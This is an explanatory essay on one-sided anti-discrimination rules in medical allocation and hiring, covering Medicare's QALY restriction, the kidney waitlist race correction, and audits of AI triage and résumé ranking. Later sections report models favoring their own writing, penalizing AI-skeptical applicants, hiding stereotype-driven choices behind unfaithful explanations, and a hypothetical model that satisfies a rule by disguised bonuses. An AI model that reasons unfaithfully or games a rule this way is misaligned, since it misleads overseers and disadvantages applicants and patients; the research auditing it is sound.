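The Affordable Care Act of 2010 contains a one-sided rule for Medicare, the federal insurance program for older and disabled people. When the government uses research comparing treatments to decide what Medicare covers or pays, it may not treat extending the life of an elderly, disabled or terminally ill person as "of lower value" than extending the life of someone younger, not disabled or not terminally ill. The rule does not forbid the reverse. It remains part of the Social Security Act, and Congress used nearly the same wording in 2022 when it allowed Medicare to negotiate drug prices. The rule does not govern a hospital's choice between two patients.

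The act also restricts a common measure of benefit, the *quality-adjusted life year* (QALY), which multiplies each year of life by a weight for the person's health. If the weight for paraplegia is 0.7, a treatment that adds ten years of life is worth 10 QALYs to someone in full health and 7 to someone with paraplegia. Medicare may not base a coverage threshold on cost per QALY or on a similar measure that discounts a life because of disability.

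A 2024 regulation from the Department of Health and Human Services covers how hospitals and other organizations that receive the department's money allocate scarce treatment. Another section of the regulation restricts any "measure, assessment, or tool" that discounts the value of extending a disabled person's life, a description that fits an AI. The regulation protects disabled people and doesn't give others a matching claim.

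| What the hospital relies on | Under the 2024 regulation |
|---|---|
| A stereotype about the disability | Forbidden as a reason to deny or limit treatment |
| The burden the patient may place on family or society | Forbidden as a reason to deny or limit treatment |
| A belief that life with a disability is worth less | Forbidden as a reason to deny or limit treatment |
| A discount on added years of life because of disability | Forbidden if it leads to unequal access to care |
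| Medical evidence that the treatment is unlikely to work for this patient | Allowed |

The regulation took effect on July 8, 2024. Texas and 16 other states sued over it that September, mainly because of its treatment of gender dysphoria and its requirements for care outside institutions. A hospital should check the regulation's current text before relying on it. The hospital should also write a separate rule for age, because the Age Discrimination Act of 1975 protects people of every age and has its own exceptions. That Act covers federally funded programs.

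### The case for these laws, and what they cost

Disabled patients have faced the penalties that these laws forbid. Alabama's 2010 plan for rationing ventilators described people with severe intellectual disabilities as possibly poor candidates, and the state dropped it in 2020 after a federal civil rights complaint. Doctors may also misjudge what life with a disability is like. *Physicians' Perceptions Of People With Disability And Their Health Care* (Iezzoni, Rao and colleagues, 2021) surveyed 714 American physicians and found that 82.4% thought people with significant disabilities have a worse quality of life. In a 1999 study by Albrecht and Devlieger, more than half of people with serious disabilities described their own quality of life as good or excellent.

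In 1987 the philosopher John Harris made a further objection to QALYs, which he called double jeopardy. A person first suffers a disability and then, because of it, has a weaker claim to treatment that would save their life. This objection holds even if the weights are accurate.

The main argument against such laws is that they can reduce the total benefit of treatment. Suppose a hospital has one free bed and two patients who will die without it. With the bed, one has an 80% chance of surviving and the other, because of a disability, has a 50% chance. Over 100 such choices, always choosing the first patient saves 80 lives on average, while drawing lots saves 65. A rule that made the hospital ignore the disability completely would therefore save 15 fewer lives on average.

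The 2024 regulation doesn't require this, because the hospital may use evidence about each patient's chance of survival. But the hospital can't discount for quality of life. If both patients have an 80% chance of survival, either choice saves the same expected number of lives, and the only loss is in QALYs, which supporters of the law would not count as a loss.

If a rule drops the discount and counts a year with paraplegia as a full year, curing paraplegia appears to achieve nothing. One solution is to count added years equally for everybody and to count improvements in health separately. Ten more years then count for 10 for each patient, and curing paraplegia for those ten years counts for another 3. But this method is somewhat inconsistent, because saving a paralyzed person and then curing her counts for 13, while saving someone who was never paralyzed counts for 10.

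Medicine also has aims other than total benefit. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) lists equal treatment and priority for the worst off among the principles in the literature. A one-sided rule gives these two principles more weight, and whoever writes it should estimate how many lives each forbidden use of age or disability would have saved.

### Correcting the kidney waiting list

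Doctors measure kidney function with a score called eGFR, which they estimate from creatinine, a waste product in the blood. The score falls as kidney disease gets worse. A transplant candidate starts building up waiting time when the score falls to 20 or when dialysis begins.

In 1999, researchers changed the formula for estimating kidney function to adjust the results of Black patients, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *An effort to remedy harm from a race-based kidney test* (2026). They relied on studies with few Black patients and on a false theory about creatinine. The adjustment raised a Black patient's score by about 16 to 18%, as ConsultantLive's *OPTN Policy Gave Back Time to Waitlisted Black Kidney Candidates* explains. A patient whose score would otherwise have been 18 got about 21, and waiting time for a transplant didn't start until the unadjusted score had fallen to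 about 17.

The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which runs the national waiting list, banned race-adjusted formulas in July 2022. From January 5, 2023, it also required hospitals to find Black candidates who would have qualified sooner under a race-neutral formula and apply for their missing waiting time. *Implementation notice* (2023), from UNOS, the nonprofit that managed the list, set a deadline of January 3, 2024, and required hospitals to notify every candidate before and after the review. According to OPTN's *Waiting time modifications for candidates affected by race-inclusive eGFR calculations*, affected candidates receive the waiting time they would have had under a race-neutral calculation, which restores them to the no-use baseline of a one-sided rule.

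By June 2025, 21,119 candidates had received credit. HealthDay's *Wait-Time Modification Policy Tied to Increase in Kidney Transplants in Black Individuals* (2026) reports a median credit of 1.7 years and a total of 51,061 years, or an average of about 2.4 years per candidate. The average is higher than the median because a few people had lost far more time than most. Of the candidates who received credit, 7,484 had a transplant during the study.

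Fewer than one in three Black candidates got any credit, which surprised Rohan Khazanchi, who led the study. Some of the rest had learned of their disease only when their kidneys failed, so they had no earlier test that could have added to their waiting time. Others may have qualified but lacked proof. *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation* describes a hospital with 274 eligible Black patients, of whom 109 received between one month and 21 years of credit. Another 104 had no laboratory records that met the requirements. The rest had already received a transplant, left the list or died.

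### Who moved down

The correction took no waiting time from anyone, just as Ana's five points took nothing from Ben's score. But waiting time helps determine who gets the next kidney, so some candidates moved down the ranking. Suppose three candidates are equally good matches for a kidney, so it goes to whoever has waited longest. Karen and Marcus are Black, and Luke is white. Marcus's old test results are missing.

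| Candidate | Wait before the correction | Wait after it | Wait if the test had never used race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luke | 3.5 years | 3.5 years | 3.5 years |
| Marcus | 3.0 years | 3.0 years | 4.0 years |
| Karen | 2.5 years | 4.2 years | 4.2 years |

Before the correction, Luke was first, Marcus second and Karen third. Afterward, Karen is first, Luke second and Marcus third. Luke would have received the next kidney without the correction, but he is still one place higher than he would have been if the test had never used race. Marcus lost a year to the faulty test, and the correction then moved Karen ahead of him. A rule that protects Black candidates from losing rank would therefore have to deal with missing records, perhaps by crediting candidates with an estimate of the time they lost.

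The transplant rate for Black candidates rose by 5.3 per 1,000 listings when the policy began. For everyone else, the rate rose by an estimated 0.6, which could easily be due to chance. Both rates then declined at the same pace. L. Ebony Boulware, a physician who was not part of the study, wrote that the findings suggest the policy "did not harm individuals of other races".

That is a fair reading if harm means a fall in a group's transplant rate, but the study can't show that no individual lost a kidney. Black candidates made up 31.1% of the study and others 68.9%. If every extra transplant had come at the expense of the others, their rate would have fallen by about

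5.3 × 31.1 / 68.9 = 2.4 per 1,000 listings.

A loss of that size is hard to detect when it is spread over a large group, and the rise in the overall transplant rate during the study could have hidden it. Any patient who got a kidney sooner because of the credit still displaced someone else.

### A favor or the end of a penalty

The network gave the credit only to Black candidates, so it can look like a racial preference. The result of the own-factor test depends on how much of the file the inspector changes. If the inspector changes only Karen's race today and leaves her old inflated score in place, she loses 1.7 years of credit, so being Black appears to help her. If the inspector also changes her race at the time of the old test, her score is never inflated and her clock starts on time, so she has 4.2 years anyway and her race makes no difference.

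The second comparison is better because the old score depended on her race. It supports the view that the network removed a penalty. The way the network set the credit also supports this view, because each patient's credit is based on their own records and limited to the time they lost. A flat credit of 1.7 years for every Black candidate would have been much harder to defend, because it would have given time to people who had lost none and too little to those who had lost the most.

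Most of the litigation concerns the delay in reform rather than the remedy. At least ten people have sued UNOS since 2023, according to Word In Black's *Ending Race-Based Test Helps Black Kidney Patients* (2026). One is Anthony Randall, a Black transplant candidate who also sued Cedars-Sinai Medical Center in Los Angeles. He claims that evidence against the adjustment had emerged by 2011, but reform came only in 2022 (Midpage, *Anthony Randall v. United Network*, 2024). In February 2026, a judge was considering whether to let his case proceed as a class action (Daily Journal, *Judge weighs class status in race-based kidney scoring suit*, 2026). The same month, a federal judge in Georgia refused to dismiss a Black veteran's suit (Law360, *Holt v. United Network for Organ Sharing et al*). UNOS has since asked to leave a proposed class action, arguing that its policy was "silent" on how hospitals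 calculated the scores (Law360, *Organ Network Says Kidney Race Bias Claims Can't Proceed*).

Critics have raised the zero-sum objection against a different kidney program, which pays hospitals to perform more transplants and at first encouraged plans to reduce racial disparities. An editorial in The Washington Times (2026) argued that this meant giving less attention to 40,000 white patients. In June 2026, the government removed the equity plans and stated that allocation decisions "should not be made on the basis of race", according to The Federalist's *Trump Admin Ends Biden's Organ-Transplant-By-Race Policy* (2026). The objection is stronger against a goal for a whole group than against the correction, which required evidence that the individual patient had lost time.

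### What language models do when they must choose

Most studies of how language models allocate care make the model choose between patients who all have a label, such as an age or a nationality. These studies can show who loses, but not whether the model lowered the loser's priority or raised the winner's.

White Circle's *KillBench* (2026) is the largest of these studies. It tested 15 models on 20 scenarios, some military and some about rescue, in more than 1.35 million runs. Each scenario has four people who are identical except for one attribute, and the model must pick one to kill or save. If the attribute made no difference, each person would be picked 25% of the time. In the *Factory Robot* scenario, a machine can save three of four workers from an explosion. The models left the Russian worker behind 34% of the time instead of 25%, a 36% increase.

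Because the four workers differ only in nationality, 25% is also the rate expected if the models ignored nationality, so KillBench can show that using nationality hurt Russians. But the models might have either penalized Russians or favored the other three, and including a worker with no stated nationality would have helped to tell which. On disability, GPT-5.3 and Gemini 3.1 Pro protected amputees more than any other group, so they did not break a rule against penalizing amputees.

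The format of the answer strongly affected whether models refused to choose. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 78% of the rescue questions when it could answer freely and none when it had to fill in a structured form. GPT-5.3's refusals fell from 37% to none. Software that feeds a model's answers into another program usually needs the structured form, so a hospital shouldn't count on a refusal to stop an improper ranking.

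In a test closer to medicine, Dickerson and colleagues gave models 14 pairs of patients who needed the same kidney and differed in age, drinking or number of dependents. They repeated the set 60 times for each model. Like most people in earlier studies, the models preferred younger patients and lighter drinkers. But people went against the majority in 17.3% of their answers, compared with 0.2% to 6.2% for the models. The models rarely chose to flip a coin when the researchers added that option.

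In another test, the patients were 30 or 70 years old, drank rarely or heavily, and were healthy or had skin cancer in remission. Two DeepSeek models always chose the younger patient, regardless of drinking or health. They would break a rule that forbids using age against older patients. The test can't show whether they favored youth or penalized age, because every patient had a stated age. The models tested, which include GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, are now old.

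Changing the question can reverse the pattern. Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce (2026), in *The Judgment-Consequence Gap*, tested 12 models on pairs of patients in which one patient's drinking, smoking, drug use or diet may have contributed to the illness. When asked who was responsible for the behavior, models and people gave nearly identical average ratings (4.43 and 4.42 out of 5). But most people gave the kidney to the other patient, while the models usually chose to decide at random. A random choice gives both patients the same chance, so it shows that the model didn't count the behavior for or against either of them. When a model does pick a patient, the design again can't show whether the model was rewarding one patient or punishing the other.

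Gibson, Crosse and colleagues (2026), in *Same Facts, Different Updates*, came closer to distinguishing a favor from a penalty by first asking each question without the factor. Four models, including GPT-5.2, split their recommendation between two patients on clinical facts alone. The researchers then added a contrast, for example that one patient was a caregiver and the other was not. The change from the first split shows the contrast's effect. But the two shares had to add up to one and both patients received a label, so a favor to one still looks the same as a penalty on the other.

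The result also depended on whether the model could see its first answer. In 16 of 32 comparisons, the average shift differed clearly between a continuing conversation and two separate ones. A hospital should therefore test the AI with the same conversation history that it will have in use.

Some of a model's choices may simply be inconsistent. Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Rank?*, had three models compare pairs of homeless households and emergency patients. They counted *circular triads*, in which the model puts A ahead of B, B ahead of C, and C ahead of A. If *T* is the number of circular triads and *T*ₘₐₓ the highest possible number, consistency is

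*ζ* = 1 − *T*/*T*ₘₐₓ.

With five patients, at most five triads can be circular, so one circular triad gives a score of 0.8. A model that chose at random between the patients in each pair would score close to zero on a long list. Llama was the most consistent within a single run, while Qwen's rankings varied least between runs.

Pokharel and colleagues did not measure differences between groups, and they point out that a model can be perfectly consistent and still biased. Their method therefore cannot show whether a model favors or penalizes a group. It is still a useful first check, because a patient's place in an inconsistent ranking depends partly on how the system resolves the contradictions.

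### A triage audit with a neutral arm

An audit can separate favors from penalties if it includes a *neutral arm*, a version of the file that doesn't state the factor. *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage* (Aljohani, Ho and colleagues, 2026) used one to test ten open models. Each model rated the urgency of 352 real cases from a children's emergency department from 1 (most urgent) to 5. It then rated each case again with one added phrase about a factor such as the family's language or insurance. The researchers instructed the models in the prompt to ignore such facts. They dropped one model from the comparison because it gave different ratings to the same file.

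The results for Qwen2.5-7B, a small general model, show what a neutral arm adds.

| Phrase added | Rated less urgent | Unchanged | Rated more urgent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speaks English | 50 | 285 | 17 |
| Needs an interpreter | 31 | 261 | 60 |

An audit that compared only these two versions would find that the model rated children who needed an interpreter as more urgent. Comparison with the neutral arm shows that the model both favored that group and penalized the other. The phrase about an interpreter moved a net 29 cases up, and the phrase about English moved a net 33 down.

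The ratings would satisfy a rule that protects patients who need an interpreter on average, but not one that protects each patient. Of the children who needed an interpreter, 31 got a less urgent rating when the file mentioned language than when it left language out.

After training on real and handbook triage cases, the same model changed only 5.4% of its ratings when the researchers added that the child needed an interpreter, down from 25.9%. It still responded to relevant information, raising the urgency of every case when the added phrase described an active seizure. MedGemma-27B-IT, a larger medical model, changed about 40% of its ratings after phrases about race or language, mostly toward less urgent, so size and medical training alone did not prevent these changes. Results for some other models are hard to reconcile. MedGemma-27B-Text-IT changed more than 70% of its ratings after such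 phrases, but in a summary covering all types of phrase, no model changed more than about 41%.

As with a pass mark, raising one child's rating doesn't lower another's, but it can move another child back in the queue. A hospital therefore has to test the order of the queue as well as the ratings.

### Wording a rule for triage

A triage rule needs two things that the hiring rule did not, a definition of harm and a limit on medical uses of the protected factor. For disability, it could read:

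In triage, the rule protects disabled patients. The AI system must use clinical findings to rate each patient's urgency separately. A disability may affect the rating only if it changes how quickly that patient could get worse or how well the specific treatment is likely to work, and the system must cite the finding that shows this. It must never lower a rating because of the quality of life it expects with a disability or the care the patient may need later. If a disability makes waiting unusually hard for a patient, the system may move that patient ahead of others with the same rating, provided this doesn't push anyone past the safe waiting time for their rating. A delay within that time does not count as harm, even to another disabled patient. The system must show the order with and without this adjustment, and the minutes each patient gains or loses. The triage nurse decides the final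 order.

The second clause allows a disability to count against a patient when the evidence supports it. This weakens the promise, but without the clause the hospital would have to ignore facts that affect who survives. Asking for the finding gives a doctor something to check and makes it harder to mistake a stereotype for a prognosis.

Under the fourth clause, Tom may go ahead of Rosa if they have the same rating and she can safely wait another ten minutes. Because the clause applies only to patients with the same rating, the favor can't override urgency.

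A rule for organs can't use a safe waiting time in this way, because a patient who misses one organ may not get another. Whoever writes the rule could favor patients only for losses that their records prove, as the kidney network did, and should decide in advance what to do for people like Marcus, whose records are missing. Reserving some organs for a protected group would avoid the need for records, but it would also help members of the group who had lost nothing.

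## How favors can do the work of penalties

The sample rules for hiring and triage permit only the favors they list. A looser rule would forbid penalties but let the AI or its operator choose which favors to give. Either could then obey the rule while the people it is meant to protect lose as many places as they would without it. There are at least six ways to do this, and a model can do some of these without anyone intending it.

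### Favoring everyone except one group

Suppose an employer's rule protects applicants over 55. The AI takes no points from anyone, but it adds five points to every applicant aged 55 or under. If the number of places is fixed, this has the same effect as taking five points from the applicants over 55.

*LLM Nepotism in Organizational Governance* (2026) found a similar pattern when it compared versions of the same résumé that expressed trust in AI, neutrality or skepticism, or did not mention AI. Models tended to prefer each of the other three versions to the skeptical one, even though the skeptical version was professional in tone and stressed checking the AI's work. Their preference for trust over neutrality was weaker and varied between models. The neutral version shows that the models mainly penalized skepticism. Comparing only the trusting and skeptical versions could have made this look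 like a reward for trust. The effect was small compared with that of real differences in qualifications.

An inspector who looks only for deductions will miss this. A better test compares the factor's average effect on each group's scores with its average effect on everyone else's.

| Group | Change due to age | Average change for the rest | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 40 | +5 | +2.5 | +2.5 |
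| 40 to 55 | +5 | +2.5 | +2.5 |
| Over 55 | 0 | +5 | −5 |

The over-55s are five points worse off than the rest, so the system fails. The test has a weakness, because an average can hide one heavily favored group. If the AI gave eight points to the under-40s, none to the middle group and four to the over-55s, the difference for the over-55s would be zero. A 60-year-old could still lose a place to a 30-year-old who had scored three points less. The inspector should therefore also check who would have won under the no-use baseline. A clause to cover both could read:

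> Age must help applicants over 55 at least as much, on average, as it helps other applicants. No applicant over 55 may lose a place they would have won if the system had ignored age.

### Favoring one's own

People often give the benefit of the doubt to those they feel close to. In *With Malice Toward None and Charity for Some*, Greenwald and Pettigrew (2014) argue that this now causes more discrimination in the United States than hostility does. They describe a manager with two equally good employees, Sylvia and Robert, whose work falls between two grades. Sylvia, whose daughter goes to school with the manager's daughter, gets the higher grade and later a promotion. Robert gets the lower grade because the manager doesn't know him as well, though the manager has nothing against him.

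In a 1971 experiment in Brooklyn, callers whose accents sounded Black or White phoned strangers, pretending to be stranded drivers who had dialed a wrong number and used their last coin. They asked the stranger to call a mechanic. White residents helped 65% of the White callers and 53% of the Black callers. If the calls had been real, this difference would have left more of the Black drivers stranded, even though declining to help is not a hostile act.

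The experiment gave residents no way to be hostile, so it could only have found differences in helping. Greenwald and Pettigrew also looked for experiments in which people could do harm, and found seven that used electric shocks or unpleasant noise. Participants in these experiments showed almost no extra hostility toward the other group, but they may have been trying not to look prejudiced. Most of the research also concerns race in the United States. There is strong evidence that favoritism alone can produce serious discrimination, but less secure evidence that it outweighs hostility. Greenwald and Pettigrew say researchers need measures with a clear neutral point to settle whether it does.

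American courts have not always treated such favoritism as discrimination. In 1993 a federal judge wrote that an employer does not intentionally discriminate just because it likes the makeup of the workforce its hiring policy produces. In 2012 the same judge let a case proceed against Merrill Lynch, which had left brokers free to choose teammates like themselves.

An AI can show a similar preference for text that it wrote. In *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, Xu, Li and Jiang took 2,245 résumés people had written before chatbots were common. Nine models each wrote an opening summary for every résumé, then chose between their own summary and the original. Bias was the rate at which a model chose its own summary minus the rate at which it chose the human one. After the researchers adjusted for measurable differences in writing, GPT-4o's bias was 82 percentage points, which corresponds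 to choosing its own summary 91% of the time. Most of the other models had a bias between 67 and 79 points, though three small ones showed much less or none.

Xu and colleagues then simulated shortlists in which ten résumés, a human version and an AI version for each of five people, competed for four interview slots. Depending on the occupation, versions written by the evaluating model were 23% to 60% more likely to reach the shortlist than the human versions. An employer could truthfully say that it never told the AI to mark down applicants who write their own résumés, but those applicants would still lose interviews.

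It is less clear that the models favor their *own* writing rather than AI writing in general. Suppose two models score résumés that each of them wrote:

| | Score from model A | Score from model B |
|---|---|---|
| Résumés by model A | 8.0 | 7.5 |
| Résumés by model B | 7.0 | 6.5 |

Neither model adds points for its own work. Model A rates its own résumés one point above model B's, but model B also rates A's résumés one point higher. The average score the models give themselves, (8.0 + 6.5) / 2 = 7.25, equals the average they give each other, (7.5 + 7.0) / 2 = 7.25.

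Żatuchin made this comparison in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026), using data from a 2025 experiment by Laurito and colleagues. In that experiment, five models chose between two descriptions of a product, research paper or film, one written by a human and the other by one of the five models. The models chose GPT-4's product descriptions 77% to 95% of the time, while human judges chose them 36% of the time. The extra preference for a model's own text averaged only 1.9 percentage points, which could easily be due to chance. The data would very probably have revealed an extra preference of five points.

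Pagan, Ebling and colleagues (2026), in *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models*, found that some AI models slightly favored cover letters they had written themselves. Nine models scored letters by eleven models, for ten jobs with 50 candidates each. When the evaluators also saw the candidate's CV, the largest preference for a model's own letters was 0.22 points on a ten-point scale, and Claude Haiku 4.5 showed no preference for its own.

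Some candidates still lost a place because of which model wrote their letter. In the worst case, the 25 stronger candidates for a job used Llama-3.1-8B, a small model that runs on a laptop, and the 25 weaker ones used DeepSeek V3.2. On average, this mismatch pushed 1.8 of the stronger candidates out of the top 25, in addition to about two who would have fallen out anyway. Pagan and colleagues traced the models' preferences mostly to style, such as how closely a letter matched the job advertisement. They tested only AI-written letters, so their results don't contradict the larger disadvantage that Xu and colleagues found for human writing.

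AI agents can also favor their own group when they hand out resources. In *When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026) put 64 agents into two groups with no meaningful difference between them. Each agent chose one of 13 ways to divide points between two recipients, and giving more to one meant giving less to the other. The agents gave more to members of their own group. This preference disappeared when the researchers told them that the other group was entirely human, but it returned when the agents were unsure whether the others were human. Their restraint therefore depends on knowing who is human, which an AI that reads online applications may not know. The study doesn't show that agents generally favor AI over people.

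To detect favoritism toward a model's own writing, an inspector can have several models write and score the same applications, as in the table for models A and B. Whatever the cause, the remedy should remove the information or dilute the preference, since an instruction may not be enough. When Xu and colleagues told GPT-4o to ignore whether a human or an AI had written the résumé, its bias fell from 82% to 61%. Letting two small models with little bias vote alongside it reduced the bias to 30%. Hiding group membership can help too. In a study of judgment rather than hiring, Lei, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Truth or Tribe*, found that agents accepted wrong answers more often from agents with similar personas, and that removing the persona descriptions greatly reduced this. For hiring, the rule could say:

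> The evaluator must not use any connection it has to an applicant, or any sign of who or what wrote the application. Before use, it must be tested on applications written by people and by several models.

### Putting one's own service first

A company that runs a ranking may also compete in it. Suppose the first four results on a search page receive 40, 25, 15 and 10 of every 100 clicks, and the company's own service deserves fourth place. If the company moves its service to first, it gains 30 clicks. The three rivals each drop one position and lose 15, 10 and 5 clicks, 30 in total, even though the company has not marked down any of them.

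In a case of this kind, the European Commission fined Google about €2.4 billion in 2017. SCL's *Google fined 2.4bn euros for preferring its own comparison shopping service* (2024) explains that Google had placed results from its own comparison shopping service above those of competitors on its general search pages in 13 European countries. The EU's highest court upheld the fine on September 10, 2024, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *The Court of Justice upholds the fine of €2.4 billion* (2024).

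Mondaq's *The CJEU confirms Google Shopping* reports that, in the court's view, favoring one's own service does not "as a general rule" depart from fair competition, but Google's conduct was discriminatory. *Discriminatory Leveraging Plus* describes the abuse as both favoring one's own service and demoting competitors, in a way that could exclude them from the market. Under ordinary competition law, the Commission must prove such a case on its particular facts.

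Article 6(5) of the Digital Markets Act forbids a "gatekeeper", a large platform designated by the European Commission, from ranking its own services and products more favorably than similar ones from other companies. The Commission doesn't have to show that the platform also demoted a rival. If the law banned only demotion, a platform could produce the same ranking by promoting its own products and services.

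Google has broken this rule too, according to the European Commission's *Case DMA.100193* (2026). The July 23, 2026 decision covers Google's services for shopping, flights, trains, lodging, local places, translation, sports results and games. Alphabet, Google's parent company, had maintained that the measures it had in place by March 2024 were enough. *Google fined €890M in its first Digital Markets Act penalty* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports a total fine of €890 million for this and for restrictions on developers in Google's app store.

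Article 6(5) is also one-sided, but it forbids favors instead of permitting them. It protects other companies by barring Google from favoring its own service, and it doesn't stop Google from ranking that service too low. A recruitment platform that also supplies its own temporary staff needs a similar rule, as does an AI assistant that recommends its developer's products. An inspector can hide who supplies each candidate or product, run the ranking again and see whether the operator's own entries fall. The inspector should also check how the page displays the entries, because a larger picture or a separate box can attract as many clicks as a higher position.

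> Rank and display the operator's own candidates, products and services by the same criteria as everyone else's.

### Reading silence as bad news

Suppose an employer lets applicants submit a test score and promises that a score can help but never hurt them. Five applicants have scores of 90, 80, 70, 60 and 50. If nobody submits a score, the AI's best estimate for each applicant is the average, 70.

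1. The applicants with 90 and 80 submit their scores, because both are above 70.
2. The AI now expects the other three to average 60, so the applicant with 70 submits.
3. The two who remain average 55, so the applicant with 60 submits.
4. Only the applicant with 50 is left, and the AI treats the missing score as a 50.

Economists call this process *unraveling*. The AI has never held a submitted score against anyone, but it has inferred from the applicant's silence that they have the lowest score. The argument assumes that everyone has a score, can submit it at no cost and understands how the AI will interpret a missing score. In practice the process may stop earlier, which can hurt people who stay silent for other reasons, such as being unable to afford the test.

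Many American colleges have made test scores optional in this way. In *Test-Optional Admissions*, Dessein, Frankel and Kartik (2023) model the policy and show that the result depends on the college's *imputation rule*, the score it assumes for applicants who submit none. They attribute the policy to social pressure. A college is worse off when the public dislikes its decisions, and the public has less reason to object to an admission or rejection when it can't see the applicant's score. They also cite research from before the Covid-19 pandemic that found the policies had limited effects on diversity and applications. The policies may have improved colleges' public rankings, because the average *submitted* score went up.

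A rule can stop the unraveling by fixing the score the AI assigns to a blank. If the AI always treats a blank as 70, the applicants with 60 and 50 can safely stay silent. With a pass mark of 65, all five applicants pass, whereas only three would pass if the AI inferred the missing scores. However, the employer can no longer tell a 70 from a 50.

The fixed score doesn't stop high scorers from displacing other applicants. If the employer has only two places and the applicants are otherwise equal, the two with 90 and 80 still get them. If the AI had ignored the test, each of the five would have had a 40% chance. A promise that silence won't count against anyone therefore works with a pass mark but not with a fixed number of places, unless the employer ignores the scores.

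An inspector can check how the AI treats a missing score by running the same file with each possible score and then with the field blank. If the blank gets the same result as a low score, such as 50, the AI is treating a missing score as evidence of a low one.

> If an applicant leaves out an optional fact, use the published default value. Do not infer the missing fact from the omission or from the rest of the file.

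### Changing the label or the baseline

A shop that charges $10 for a haircut when the customer pays cash and $10.30 when the customer uses a credit card can describe the difference as a 30-cent surcharge for cards or a discount for cash. A New York law forbade surcharges for cards but allowed discounts for cash. A hair salon and four other businesses challenged the law in *Expressions Hair Design v. Schneiderman* (2017). They wanted to advertise the lower price and call the difference a surcharge, because they thought this would make the cost of cards clearer to customers.

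The Supreme Court treated the law, as applied to these businesses, as a restriction on how they could describe their prices rather than on how much they could charge. It left the appeals court to decide whether that restriction violated the right to free speech. In 2018 New York's highest court interpreted the law to mean that a shop may charge card users more if it posts the full card price in dollars and cents. Customers can then see what they would pay by card, whatever the shop calls the difference.

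A one-sided rule has the same weakness if it bans penalties by name. Suppose a rule protects people who have taken a career break, and measures harm against the employer's "standard score". This year the employer lowers everyone's standard score by five points, then gives five points back to applicants without a break as a "continuity bonus". A woman returning to work who would have scored 82 last year now scores 77. If the pass mark is still 80, she fails, even though the AI has deducted nothing from the new standard score.

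An inspector can find this by scoring the same files with last year's method. The own-factor test also finds it and doesn't depend on any label, because the woman's score rises from 77 to 82 if the inspector removes the break from her file. An employer may have good reasons to revise its scoring, so the rule should not freeze the baseline forever. It can require a comparison instead:

> Favors and penalties must be measured from the base score defined in the dated appendix. Anyone who wants to change that definition must first score the same files under both the old and new definitions. The change must not be adopted if it lowers protected applicants relative to others because of the factor.

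### Using a stand-in, or choosing reasons to fit the winner

An AI that may not penalize Ana for being 58 could give Ben five points for having graduated recently, which makes graduation year a stand-in for age. The AI could also leave the criteria vague and choose its reasons after it has chosen the winner. It would say that technical skills matter most if Ben's are better, or that references matter most if his are better. Its report would contain only favorable statements about Ben and wouldn't mention Ana's age.

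People adjust how much weight they give different qualifications to favor one candidate, apparently without noticing. Greenwald and Pettigrew describe a 2002 experiment by Hodson, Dovidio and Gaertner in which White participants compared a White and a Black college applicant, one with better grades and the other with better test scores. Participants who scored relatively high on a measure of prejudice gave more weight to whichever measure favored the White applicant. In similar experiments from 2004, most choices favored the Black applicant, and participants again adjusted the importance of the qualifications to justify their choices.

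Language models' explanations can also omit what influenced their answers. Turpin and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 questions about two people, with weak evidence about each, and then swapped the evidence in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. The models sometimes chose the same person both times, in line with a stereotype, and changed how they weighed the evidence to justify the choice. Their explanations did not mention the stereotype. Both models are old, but Claude 4 Sonnet's written reasoning also never mentioned race or gender in the hiring decisions that changed with the candidate's race or gender.

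An inspector should therefore pay more attention to what changes a decision than to the reasons the AI gives. If the AI picks Ben over Ana for his skills, the inspector can swap the two applicants' skills and references, and Ana should then win for the same reason. If the AI now gives more weight to references, it is fitting its reasons to the person. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026) offers a useful design for testing stand-ins. It had 18 models compare anonymized résumés containing social or cultural clues with neutral versions listing the same qualifications, and presented each pair in both orders. A fair evaluator would choose each version half the time.

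A ban on every stand-in would go too far, because almost any fact about a career is related to age. Recent training may also be a real qualification. The author can require a link to the work and fix the weights in advance:

> Use only the listed criteria, with the weights set before anyone reads the files. Do not use a fact because it indicates age. Report the score on each criterion for every applicant, including those rejected.

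The inspector also needs to check the weights, since an employer who knows the applicant pool could choose weights that favor Ben. The inspector can ask for evidence that recent graduates do the job better, and compare the ranking with one that leaves out graduation year.

### Evasion and drift

The clearest evidence of deliberate choices comes from institutions. Google chose the layout of its search pages, colleges choose how to treat missing scores, and merchants openly choose whether to call a price difference a discount or a surcharge. These cases show that an operator can get the result it wants through favors or labels, but they don't prove that any operator planned to get around a rule. The Commission did not need to prove such a motive to apply Article 6(5). None of the cases involves an AI that set out to evade a one-sided rule.

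The models in these studies preferred AI-written résumés and avoided applicants who are skeptical of AI, though nobody told them to. But none of the studies trained a model under a one-sided rule, so they don't show that such a rule pushes a model toward the favors the rule permits.

Training could plausibly lead a model to replace deductions for one group with bonuses for everyone else. Suppose past recruiters marked disabled applicants down by six points. A developer trains a model to reproduce the recruiters' rankings, but also penalizes it in training whenever it deducts points for disability. The model can reproduce the old rankings exactly, without any forbidden deductions, by adding six points for every applicant who is not disabled. No one intended this, and a report that counts only deductions would show complete success. A developer could test for the problem by training two copies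 of the model, one with the penalty for deductions and one without, and comparing the places that disabled applicants win under each.

Whether the favor is evasion or drift affects who is to blame. An inspector can check the operator's instructions and when the favor first appeared. If the model behaves the same way for other employers, its training is a more likely cause than one employer's plan. The applicant loses the place in either case, so the clauses should apply without proof of intent. An operator who learns of the drift and keeps using the model has also chosen to let it continue.

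### What it costs to close every route

Each clause limits the AI's freedom to favor people. The comparison with the average of the rest limits it most if the rule protects every group, because the group that gains least can match the others' average only if all groups gain the same amount. The AI then can't favor any age group over another, just as it can't when the own-factor test protects every value.

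If the rule protects only disabled applicants, it still allows the four points that D received in the contest for three traineeships. But the AI can't decide on its own to give someone six points, make an unlisted allowance for a gap in employment or accept an unusual qualification as a substitute. Such a decision might help a person whose circumstances the rule's author didn't foresee. It might also be a disguised favor to somebody else, and a clause strict enough to prevent disguised favors will often prevent the legitimate help too.

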